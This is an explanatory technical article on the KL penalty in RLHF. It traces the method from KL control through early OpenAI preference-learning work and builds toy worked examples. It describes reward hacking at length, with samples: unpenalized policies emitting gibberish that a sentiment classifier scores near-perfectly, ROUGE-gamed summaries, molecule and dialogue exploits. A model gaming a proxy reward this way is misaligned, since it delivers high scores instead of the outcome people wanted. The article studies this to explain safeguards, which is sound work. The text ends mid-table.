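# Degenerate text and the KL penalty in early reinforcement learning from human feedback

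## How is a language model trained on human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to produce text people prefer. People compare samples of the model's output, a second network learns to predict their choices as a numerical score, and further training pushes the language model toward high-scoring outputs. In early experiments, models trained only to raise this score ended up writing gibberish that scored almost perfectly. The usual remedy is to add a penalty, based on a quantity called the KL divergence, for moving away from the text the model would have produced before this training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this penalty as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

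Much of the early evidence comes from a single OpenAI project. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a short excerpt from a book, and paid labelers looked for either a "positive and happy" or a "vividly descriptive" continuation. The other two were summarizing Reddit posts and summarizing news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. About 5,000 human comparisons were enough for each continuation task, while the main summarization models took 60,000. With the penalty in place, labelers preferred the trained model to the original in 88% of cases for positive sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness, according to OpenAI's own account, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). The researchers also ran a version of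 the sentiment task in which a classifier trained on Amazon reviews replaced the labelers, so that they could compute the reward exactly.

### The language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has 50,257 of them. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

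ρ(x₀ x₁ … xₙ₋₁) = ρ(x₀) · ρ(x₁ | x₀) · … · ρ(xₙ₋₁ | x₀ … xₙ₋₂)

If the model gives "very" a probability of 0.1 after "The soup was", and then gives "good" a probability of 0.3, the continuation "very good" has a probability of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. We write ρ(y|x) for the probability that the model continues a prompt x with an output y. Every string of tokens has some probability, though for most strings it is tiny.

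In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. A language model is a policy if we treat the text it outputs as its action. RLHF starts with two identical copies of one model, the policy π and the reference model ρ. Training changes π but leaves ρ fixed.

The reference model can be a pretrained network that has already been trained further. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues first gave GPT-2 some ordinary further training on books. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a larger follow-up at OpenAI, started from models already fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts.

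### From choices to a score

Nobody can write down a formula for "vividly descriptive", so the score has to come from human choices. Labelers in the 2019 study read a prompt with four candidate outputs and picked the best one. Showing four outputs is more efficient than showing two because the labeler reads the prompt only once for all of them. An earlier version of the study asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their standards drifted as the policy's outputs changed. Comparisons avoid some of these problems, but they are also noisy. When the researchers themselves labeled sentiment and Reddit summaries, two of them chose the same output out of four only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks.

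The reward model, r, is a network that learns to predict these choices. Ziegler and colleagues built it from a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt and an output. Training adjusts the network to make the following loss small:

loss(r) = −E[ log( exp r(x, y_b) / Σᵢ exp r(x, yᵢ) ) ]

Here y_b is the output that the labeler picked, the sum runs over all four candidates, and E is the average over the collected comparisons. In words: exponentiate the four scores and divide each by their total, which turns them into four probabilities; take the probability of the output the person actually chose; the loss is the negative logarithm of that. Suppose the scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0. The first output then gets a probability of 0.61, and if the labeler did choose it, the loss is 0.49. If the labeler chose one of the outputs with score 0,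 the loss is 2.49, and training will push that output's score up and the others down. (The 2019 paper prints the formula without its minus sign, which a loss needs.)

Stiennon and colleagues used pairs, for which the same loss takes a simpler form:

loss(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) ) ]

The function σ turns the difference in two texts' scores into the probability that the labeler prefers the first text. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) still describes reward models trained on it as the standard choice.

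Both formulas depend only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score for a prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so a raw score of 4 has no meaning by itself. Both teams therefore normalized the scores. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled them to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference model's own outputs, and Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written summaries to 0.

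The reward model's score is a proxy reward. The true reward is human judgment, which affects training only through the collected labels.

### Raising the probability of high-scoring outputs

In the reinforcement learning step, the policy then repeatedly writes an output for a prompt, and the reward model scores it. Both OpenAI teams used the algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which makes an output more probable if it scored better than expected and less probable if it scored worse. PPO also limits how far one update can move the policy by ignoring any further gain once a sampled token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction. Lambert explains that updates can become destructively large without a constraint of this kind.

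PPO limits how much the policy changes in each round of updates, measured from the version that generated the latest batch of samples. Over a long run, small changes can still add up and take the policy far from its starting point. The training runs were long. Ziegler and colleagues had the policy generate 2 million outputs per run, compared with at most 60,000 human labels.

### KL divergence and the penalized reward

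To charge the policy for its total drift, one needs a measure of that drift. KL divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outputs:

KL(π, ρ) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The KL divergence is calculated by dividing the policy's probability for each output by the reference model's, taking the log of that ratio, and averaging the logs, with each output weighted by how often the policy produces it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72.

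Take an invented case in which only three continuations of "The soup was" are possible, and training has moved some probability from the second to the third:

| Output | ρ | π | log(π/ρ) | π · log(π/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "cold" | 0.49 | 0.30 | −0.49 | −0.15 |
| "joy joy joy" | 0.01 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.60 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.45 |

The divergence is 0.45 nats, all of it due to the odd third output, which the policy now produces twenty times as often as the reference model would. If the two distributions were identical, it would be 0. It also depends on which distribution is used for weighting. Swapping π and ρ gives 0.21 nats, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, although people often call it one.

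Real text has too many possible outputs to sum over, so the training program estimates the divergence from samples. As Lambert explains, it samples outputs from the policy, computes the log-probability of each under the policy and the original model, and averages the differences. The difference for a whole text is the sum of the differences for its tokens. For the style tasks, where an output is 24 tokens long, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10 nats on sentiment and 6 on descriptiveness. A divergence of 10 nats means that a typical output is about 22,000 times more probable under the policy than under the original model, or a factor of about 1.5 per token.

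The penalized reward puts the two parts together:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

PPO maximizes R instead of r. The first term is the reward model's score for the output. The log ratio measures how much more probable the output is under the policy than under the reference model. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of log ratio. The average amount subtracted over the policy's own outputs is β times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is why it is called a KL penalty.

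If "joy joy joy" had a score of 3 in the example above, its penalized reward would be 2.7 with a β of 0.1 and 0 with a β of 1. The log ratio for "cold" is negative, so the same term slightly increases its reward.

Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Given how they scaled the scores, at a β of 0.1 an output ten nats away from the reference model must score one standard deviation higher to offset the penalty. For the style tasks, they adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near its target.

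### Which texts the reward model learned from

The reward model's training data contain only texts that a language model or a person produced. In the simplest version of the 2019 procedure, all of them were short continuations sampled from the reference model, 20,000 in total from 5,000 comparisons of four outputs each. Stiennon and colleagues drew on more sources, including the current policy, the initial policy, several baselines and the human-written summaries, but every text was still meant, in some sense, to be a normal summary.

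The policy, however, can produce any string of tokens, and the reward model will score any string it receives. A 24-token continuation built from GPT-2's vocabulary can take more than 10¹¹² forms. Nearly all of these are nonsense that the reference model would almost never generate, so labelers never compared them with anything, and the loss function doesn't directly constrain their scores. The reward model still scores them by extrapolating from the ordinary text it was trained on, and some of those scores may be very high.

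None of this causes trouble at the start of training, when the policy's outputs look just like the labeled ones. Optimization causes the trouble, because each update shifts the policy toward whatever scores well, including off-distribution texts, which are unlike those the reward model was trained on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on texts like those in its training data and on texts the optimized policy writes. A reward model that does very well on the first kind of text can do badly on the second. *The Flip Side of RLHF* likewise says that reward models trained on fixed data fail when the policy drifts away from that data.

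Ziegler and colleagues anticipated the problem. One remedy they tried was to keep collecting labels during training, on fresh samples from the changing policy, and to retrain the reward model 19 times. This seemed to help with summarization but made no clear difference on the style tasks. The process was slow and awkward to run, and they concluded that collecting labels in large batches between training runs would be a better compromise.

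Many later pipelines keep the reward model fixed while the policy trains. *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from September 2026, for example, uses the prompts from a public dataset of human preferences but not the human choices. A ready-made reward model supplies every reward for the policy's outputs. The developers also considered a second dataset, with broader and more complex instructions, but found that the reward model had difficulty scoring the policy's answers to those prompts consistently.

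## What text came out when nothing held the model back?

Ziegler and colleagues trained two policies without the KL penalty and printed samples from both to show what the penalty prevents. The reward in these runs came from the sentiment classifier that stood in for the labelers, not from a reward model fitted to human choices, and no labeler compared any of the outputs.

The classifier was a six-layer Transformer, the same type of network as GPT-2 but much smaller. It had learned from a balanced set of Amazon reviews to predict whether a review was positive or negative. Now its input was a book excerpt followed by the policy's continuation, and its output was the reward.

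One policy maximized this reward and nothing else. The other also received an entropy bonus, which is a reward for keeping outputs varied. The researchers printed two continuations for each of three prompts, and the table gives one of each pair:

| End of the prompt | Reference model | No penalty, no bonus | Entropy bonus only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He had given her so much and she" | "had been unable to give it back." | "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" | "initially initiallyprisingly easilyprisingly Liam! Love this ride instantly tightly" |
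| "You didn't come here, wearing that" | "corset and corset and a blasted corset. If" | "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" | "initially relativelyprisingly instantlyprisingly Liam Liam! Love this ride instantly" |
| "Like maybe he" | "was just on the ground." | "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" | "instantly initially overwhelmingly Chloe! Love this ride instantly instantly instantly tightly" |

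The third prompt is about a man who may have missed a flight that exploded. It made no difference to the policy without a bonus, whose six printed continuations are all identical. (The odd string "prisingly" is a piece of "surprisingly".)

Both policies had an average score of about +8.0. The score is in log odds, the logarithm of the probability p that the text is positive divided by the probability that it is negative:

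s = log( p / (1 − p) ), so p = eˢ / (1 + eˢ)

For s = 8, eˢ is about 2,981, so the odds are 2,981 to 1. The classifier therefore assigns this gibberish a probability p of 2,981/2,982, or 99.97%, of being a positive review.

Using log odds as the reward also means that a policy whose text is already plainly positive can still earn much more reward by making it more extreme. Going from a score of 8 to 9 raises the probability by only 0.02 percentage points, but it earns as much extra reward as going from 0 to 1, which raises the probability from 50% to 73%.

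### Why training settles on one string

Without a penalty, the quantity that training maximizes for a given prompt is the average score:

E[r] = Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x, y)

A weighted average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so the policy with the highest average score gives a probability of 1 to the highest-scoring string and 0 to everything else. Take the three continuations of "The soup was" from the last section, and suppose "good" scores 1, "cold" scores 0 and "joy joy joy" scores 3. The reference model averages 0.53. The partly trained policy, which writes "joy joy joy" a fifth of the time, averages 1.10, and a policy that always writes it averages 3. Any probability left on "good" lowers the average, even though "good" is a perfectly fine continuation.

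Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this "distribution collapse" and argue that maximizing reward alone inevitably causes it. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes the end point as a minimal-entropy model that generates only a small set of top-scoring sequences.

That result describes the ideal optimum, which a real training run may not find. PPO learns only from strings that the policy samples. As one string becomes more probable, the policy samples the alternatives less often, until it has almost nothing left to compare that string with. The string about sound that "flowed instantly" is probably not the best of the 10¹¹² possibilities. The policy with the entropy bonus reached about the same average score with quite different strings, which suggests that a great many pieces of gibberish score around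 +8 and that the first policy happened to settle on one of them.

Cheerful English would also score well, but gibberish can score higher because of what the classifier learned. It was trained to separate good reviews from bad ones, and customers write both in more or less normal English, so grammar helps little in telling them apart. Words of praise help a lot, and a classifier can do fairly well by counting them. A simple one might give a point for each "easily" or "instantly" and nothing for other words. "The lid came off easily" would then score 1, while "easily easily easily" would score 3 and is shorter. With only 24 tokens to fill, every "the" takes a place that could have gone to another "easily".

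The real classifier was a neural network that could take word order into account, and Ziegler and colleagues did not examine which features it had learned. The word-counting explanation is therefore likely but unconfirmed. It does fit the samples, which consist largely of adverbs one could expect in a satisfied customer's review.

The continuation stops depending on the prompt for a similar reason. The classifier scores the prompt and continuation as one text, so the prompt can shift the score, but no part of the reward depends on whether the continuation follows from it. If the same string scores very well after every prompt, the policy gets little extra reward for adapting to each one.

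The reference model supplied only the policy's starting weights, which don't guarantee that the policy will keep writing English. The formula for the average score contains no ρ, and nothing in it favors English over any other arrangement of tokens. Each update can overwrite some of what the network learned in pretraining without lowering the reward.

### Why the entropy bonus did not help

Collapse onto one string looks like a lack of variety, so a reward for variety seems a natural remedy. The usual measure of variety is entropy:

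H(π) = −Σ_y π(y|x) · log π(y|x)

It is 0 for a policy that always writes the same thing, and log N for a policy that chooses evenly among N strings. If training maximizes the average score plus α times the entropy, then the best policy has the form

π(y|x) ∝ exp( r(x, y) / α )

The bonus prevents collapse because every string keeps some probability. However, a string's probability depends only on its score, so a sentence and a jumble that both score 8 are equally likely, and a jumble that scores 9 is more likely than either.

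Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 30 nats for the bonus. Taken over a whole 24-token continuation, that is as much variety as an even choice among e³⁰, or about 10 trillion, strings. It is far below the roughly 260 nats that completely random tokens would have. Even if a hundred different tokens could sensibly come next at every position, sensible continuations would make up only about one in 10⁶⁵ of all strings. A policy can therefore easily find 10 trillion high-scoring strings, none of which is a sentence.

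The samples look like the result of such a search. All six contain the words "Love this ride instantly", and they differ mostly in the words before that phrase, where adverbs swap with one another and with the name Liam. This variation satisfies the bonus while lowering the score little or not at all.

Changing the size of the bonus wouldn't have solved the problem either. As α shrinks, the policy approaches a single top-scoring string, and as α grows, it approaches random tokens. No setting in between singles out English. In fact, an entropy bonus is mathematically the same as a KL penalty whose reference model picks every token at random:

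KL(π, uniform) = log N − H(π)

Here N is the number of possible strings. The policy does have an anchor in this case, but the anchor is noise.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the usual KL penalty with an entropy bonus when training Pythia language models of 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues had fixed the length of responses at 24 tokens, but here the length could vary. A policy can increase an entropy bonus that is summed over tokens just by writing longer answers, so the researchers scaled the bonus by the length of the response.

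### Earlier cases with other rewards

Researchers had run into damaged output before 2019, with rewards unrelated to Amazon reviews. The oldest commonly used method rewarded a summary for its ROUGE score, which measures how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher took a network trained to imitate human summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, then trained it further on ROUGE alone.

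Their printed example summarizes an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, who missed what would have been his 100th race for McLaren. The summary opens with two good sentences and then falls apart, ending "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It has a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, while the imitation-trained network's summary of the same article gets 41.58. Human raters were less impressed. Five people rated each summary of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10:

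| Training | Average ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The fragments probably raised the score because a stray "In" or "And" can match a word in the human summary without belonging to a sentence. The network trained on both objectives kept some of the gain in ROUGE and produced the most readable summaries. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 instead, which counts matching pairs of words, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

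Still, the summary of the Button article is about Jenson Button. ROUGE compares each output with a human summary of that article, so no single string can score well on every article. This supports the explanation above that the sentiment policy ignored its prompts because its reward didn't require a connection to them.

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody, then rewarded it for following rules of composition that they had written by hand, such as staying in key and repeating motifs. Their main models also had a term that kept them close to the original network, an early form of the KL penalty. For comparison, they trained one model on the rules alone. The original network assigned that model's notes an average log probability of −3.65, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.026. This is about 1/38,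 the probability that each note would get from a random guess among the 38 possible actions.

That number measures distance from real songs, not how the melodies sounded, and the listening study didn't include the rules-only model. The paper's second experiment, on molecules written as strings of letters, shows the exploitation more directly. While designing the reward, Jaques and colleagues noticed that the model could exploit it by writing "N" repeatedly or producing a long run of carbon atoms, "CCCCC…". They added penalties for strings that were shorter than anything in the training data or had longer runs of carbon, but each penalty blocks only one exploit that someone has already noticed.

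The dialogue experiment in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) is closer to the OpenAI work. The reward combined several signs of a good conversation. Most of them depended on the human partner, including cheerful replies, laughter and long messages, but the chatbot also earned reward for asking questions, which it could do on its own. The version with no KL term asked a question in every turn and used all 30 tokens it was allowed. In the conversation printed in the paper, two of its three replies begin with the same words, "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting."

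People who chatted with this version rated its fluency at 2.36 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.24 for the same learning method with a KL term. Exploitation of the reward explains only part of the low rating. The chatbot also learned from a fixed batch of 14,232 exchanges and could not try out new replies. The learning method tends to overestimate the value of replies that such a batch hardly covers, and without trying them, training could not correct those estimates. Another baseline, which chose its replies almost at random, was rated higher for diversity than the version without a KL term (3.13 against 2.20) but lower for fluency (1.87). The samples with the entropy bonus were also more varied but no more readable.

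### A correct reward and broken English

ROUGE, composition rules and counts of questions are rough substitutes for what people want, so one could blame the score in all of these cases. The negotiation experiment in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) is harder to explain this way. Two agents exchanged messages to divide a set of books, hats and balls. Each agent had private values for the items, and its reward was the points it won in the final deal, or nothing if the two disagreed. These points were the actual goal of the game, with no learned score in between.

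The agents began by imitating 5,808 negotiations between people. When the researchers then updated both agents through reinforcement learning, the messages drifted away from human language. Lewis's slides about the project, *Deal of No Deal?*, show an exchange in which one agent writes "i can i i everything else" followed by a row of periods, and the other answers "balls have zero to me to me to me" and keeps repeating "to me".

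The reward correctly measured the deal, but it didn't cover the language. A message was useful if it led the other agent, which was also changing, to accept a good split. Neither agent needed the messages to be in English. *Deal or no deal*, Facebook's announcement of the work, says the agents developed their own language for negotiating. The printed dialogue isn't enough to establish this, because it comes without a score and the repeated phrases may have carried no information.

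Lewis and colleagues froze one of the agents as an imitator of people, so the other had to write messages that such a partner would respond to. They also added an update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. These changes kept the language usable, but they made success against the frozen agent a substitute for the real goal, success against human negotiators. Reinforcement learning raised the average score against the frozen agent from 5.4 to 7.1, but the score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3, and the share of those negotiations that ended in agreement fell from 76.5% to 67.3%. Lewis and colleagues observed that their goal-driven agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the frozen agent than on people.

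*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) used the same game with newer language models and found that practice between models still made their dialogues less diverse.

### Repetition without any reward

Language models can also get stuck in loops without being trained on a reward. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave the version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues would later use the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. They generated a continuation with beam search, a method that searches for highly probable text by extending several promising candidates at once. The continuation soon repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. When they drew each token at random according to the model's probabilities, the loop disappeared, but the text became incoherent and began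 to mention "Bolivian Cavalleros".

These loops come from searching for the most probable text. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next more probable, so a search for high probability tends to stay in a loop once it has entered one. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, leaves the model unchanged but draws each token at random from the smallest set of candidates that together hold most of the probability. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, instead blame the training objective, which in their analysis makes the model give too much probability to repeats and common words. They changed the training to discourage this.

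On either account, the reference model gives a loop very high probability, but it would almost never write "These These These sound flowed". Suppose it gave each token in a 24-token string like this a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that always wrote that string would have a KL divergence of 166 nats, far beyond the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for sentiment. A policy that always wrote a loop the reference model favors would have a very small KL divergence. Nucleus sampling would not fix the collapsed policy, because the policy gives hardly any probability to other strings.

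Reinforcement learning can even nearly eliminate ordinary repetition. In the melody experiment, 63.3% of the original network's notes belonged to an excessively repeated stretch. The share fell close to zero after training that heavily penalized such repeats and discouraged departures from the original network.

The two problems can't always be told apart by looking at the text. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes an independent attempt to use OpenAI's code on folk tunes, with a weakened KL penalty. Many of the bad samples repeated the same note patterns over and over, much like ordinary loops, and the reward model seemed unable to penalize exact repetition. The experimenter eventually wrote a long blacklist of note patterns by hand, so that any tune containing one would automatically count as bad.

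## Where did the KL penalty come from, and how does it keep text readable?

An entropy bonus keeps the policy close to choosing tokens at random, so it could not restore readable English. The KL penalty in RLHF instead keeps the policy close to a language model. Its mathematics comes from control theory, the study of how to steer systems such as robots, and had little to do with faulty rewards there.

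### A cost for changing what a system does by itself

The survey *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) traces "KL control" back to Emanuel Todorov and Hilbert Kappen. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov started from a system that moves at random between states when nobody interferes. Some states carry a penalty. A controller can rescale the probabilities of the moves, but this adds a penalty equal to the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the original ones.

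Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, gives the example of a fair coin with a penalty of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If biasing the coin carried no penalty, the best choice would be a coin that always lands tails. With a KL penalty for biasing it, that coin has a total penalty of 0.69, more than the average of 0.50 for the fair coin. The lowest average total is 0.38, for a coin that lands heads 27% of the time.

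*A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains that without such a cost, the best controller would trivially send the system to the lowest-cost state every time. The sentiment policy collapsed in the same way, though here nothing is wrong with the costs.

KL control was attractive mainly because it made hard problems solvable. Finding the best action normally requires a search at every state, but the KL cost gives a formula for the best action and makes the remaining equations linear. Todorov used this to find shortest paths through a map of 190,914 internet routers about five times faster than with a standard method.

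In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) applied the idea to whole sequences of moves. They showed that the best controller gives each sequence its original probability multiplied by the exponential of minus its cost, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. They also pointed out that computing these probabilities is a statistical inference problem, a point raised again in the debate over RLHF.

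The scheme applies easily to a language model, where the undisturbed behavior is ordinary next-token prediction and a sequence of moves is a text.

### Melodies and dialogue

Jaques and colleagues brought KL control to pretrained sequence models in their 2017 melody experiment. They drew on two earlier algorithms, Ψ-learning and G-learning. Ψ-learning penalized divergence from the previous iteration's policy, which slows change but lets it add up, much as PPO does. G-learning penalized divergence from a uniform policy, which is equivalent to an entropy bonus. Jaques and colleagues instead penalized divergence from a frozen copy of the network that had learned from real songs.

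They also gave a new reason for the penalty. They argued that hand-written rewards often "cannot be fully trusted", and that their own rules of composition didn't fully capture what makes a melody pleasant. Earlier projects had used pretraining mainly to give reinforcement learning a good start, then let reinforcement learning overwrite what the network had learned. With the frozen copy, the rules could correct particular faults while the network kept the rest of what it had learned from the data.

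Their objective, in this report's notation, was

E[r] / c − KL(π, ρ)

Multiplying the objective by c gives E[r] − c · KL(π, ρ), so c is what later papers call β. The share of notes that belonged to a motif rose from 5.9% in the original network to about 75% in the two best versions, and listeners clearly preferred the melodies of all the penalized versions to the original network's. A larger c would have kept the notes closer to real songs, but the researchers chose 0.5 because they thought those melodies sounded best. People still choose β largely by trying values and looking at the output.

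The 2019 dialogue experiment also needed the penalty because the chatbot's value estimates were unreliable for replies unlike those in its fixed batch of conversations. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* therefore used a pretrained dialogue model as the reference, because replies to which this model assigns high probability are more likely to resemble the batch. OpenAI's researchers made nearly the same argument a few months later, but about scores from a reward model instead of value estimates.

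Lambert dates the first use of the penalty to dialogue agents, though the melodies are two years older than this experiment.

### What the penalty was for in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues credit both of these projects for the penalty and name three purposes for it. To begin with, it acts as an entropy bonus. This is easiest to see if we split it into two parts:

−β KL(π, ρ) = β H(π) + β E[ log ρ(y|x) ]

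E is the average over the policy's own outputs. H(π) is the policy's entropy, so this term rewards varied outputs. The other term rewards text that is probable under the reference model. In the soup example from the first section, the partly trained policy has an entropy of 1.03 nats and an average log ρ of −1.48, so the KL divergence is 1.48 − 1.03 = 0.45 nats.

The penalty needs both its entropy part and its likelihood part. The entropy part alone gave the strings about Liam and the ride. The likelihood part alone would again favor a single output, the one with the highest value of r + β log ρ. If β were large, that output would be close to the most probable text under the reference model, which for GPT-2 is often a loop. Jaques and colleagues tried a version without the entropy part and noted that its best policy always picks the same next note after a given sequence. They had to add randomness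 when generating melodies to get variety.

The penalty's second purpose was to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. The reward model was trained mostly on samples from ρ, so texts that are probable under ρ tend to resemble the reward model's training data. This protection is indirect because a text's probability under ρ only measures how ordinary it is, and the reward model can still score an ordinary text wrongly.

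For the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition. Labelers judged whether a continuation was happy or descriptive, and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. The labels could provide little information about coherence anyway, because all four candidates came from a language model and were about equally coherent. The sentiment classifier did not require a continuation to relate to the prompt, but the penalty discouraged unrelated continuations because the reference model gives them a low probability ρ(y|x).

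A year later, Stiennon and colleagues listed only two purposes for the penalty: preventing collapse onto one kind of output, and keeping outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. They didn't need the third because their labelers judged a summary's overall quality, which includes whether it makes sense.

### The best policy under the penalty

The penalized objective for a prompt x is

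J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π, ρ)

To find the policy that maximizes it, take the reference model's probability for each output, multiply it by exp(r/β), and divide by the total so that the results sum to 1:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

To see that nothing can do better, take the logarithm of the first formula and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

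Now put this expression into J in place of r. The terms with ρ cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions are the same, so J is largest when π equals π*. This is Kappen and colleagues' result, with a reward in place of a cost.

The table shows the best policy for the three continuations of "The soup was", with scores of 1 for "good", 0 for "cold" and 3 for "joy joy joy":

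| β | "good" | "cold" | "joy joy joy" | Average score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.61 |

With a large β, the policy hardly changes. At β = 1, most of the change is from "cold" to "good", as intended. At β = 0.1, the policy almost always produces the odd output, because its 2-point reward advantage over "good" multiplies its odds relative to "good" by e²⁰, or about 485 million, while the reference model favored "good" by only 50 to 1.

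The formula also explains why the text stays readable. For any two outputs a and b,

π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = ( ρ(a|x) / ρ(b|x) ) · exp( (r(x, a) − r(x, b)) / β )

If both outputs have the same score, the exponential is 1, and their odds are the same as under the reference model. A sentence therefore remains more likely than a jumble with the same score, by the same enormous factor as before. An entropy bonus could not preserve this advantage. The reward is needed only to favor some texts over others, because the model's knowledge of what text looks like still comes from pretraining.

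### The reference model as a prior

Korbak and Perez argue that this formula is best understood as Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule starts from a prior, the probability of each possibility before seeing any evidence. It multiplies each prior probability by how well that possibility accounts for the evidence, then rescales the results to sum to 1. These new probabilities are the posterior. In the formula for π*, the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the factor representing the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior.

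The match is exact if we treat exp(r) as the probability that a text is acceptable. This requires scores of 0 or less, but subtracting a constant from every score leaves π* unchanged. With β = 1, the best policy then has the same distribution as the reference model's acceptable outputs. We could get this distribution without any training by generating texts from the reference model and discarding each with probability 1 − exp(r).

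Suppose a flawed judge gives "good" a 0.8 probability of being acceptable, "cold" 0.2 and "joy joy joy" 0.9. With β = 1, the probability of "joy joy joy" rises only from 1% to 1.8%, while that of "good" rises from 50% to 79%. The judge's mistake does little harm because the prior gives the odd output such a low probability.

A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. Setting β to 0.1 raises each acceptance probability to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had all approved the text. The probability of "Joy joy joy" then rises to 6%. But there is only one judge, so its mistake is counted ten times. At the values of β common in RLHF, the prior therefore protects against degenerate text less well than the word "Bayesian" may suggest.

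Korbak and Perez go further, arguing from the equivalence that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without the penalty, they argue, collapse would be a problem even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because a language model should not give the single best text every time. Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes a slightly different divergence and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. They infer that the penalized method works because it matches a target distribution.

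The equality J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*) also means that calling the task inference changes nothing about the training, since maximizing penalized reward and approaching π* are the same task. The Bayesian view is still useful for sorting failures. Either π* itself is bad, because the reward or β is wrong, or π* is fine and training has failed to reach it. More training can help in the second case and may make the first worse. Korbak and Perez concede that their account so far offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

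The general idea was also older than RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), a tutorial, lists several names under which researchers had already studied the connection between reinforcement learning and probabilistic inference, including KL-divergence control and maximum entropy reinforcement learning.

### What gibberish costs

An example shows how the penalty affects strings like those from the unpenalized runs. Suppose a 24-token piece of gibberish scores 8 and has a log probability of −240 under the reference model, or −10 per token. Suppose also that fluent, happy continuations each score 5 and have a total probability of 0.1 under the reference model.

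A policy that always writes the gibberish has a KL divergence of 240 nats, so its penalized reward is 8 − 240β. A policy that writes only the fluent continuations, in the same proportions as the reference model, makes each of them ten times as probable as the reference model does. Its divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats, so its penalized reward is 5 − 2.3β.

| β | Always gibberish | Fluent and happy |
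|---|---|---|
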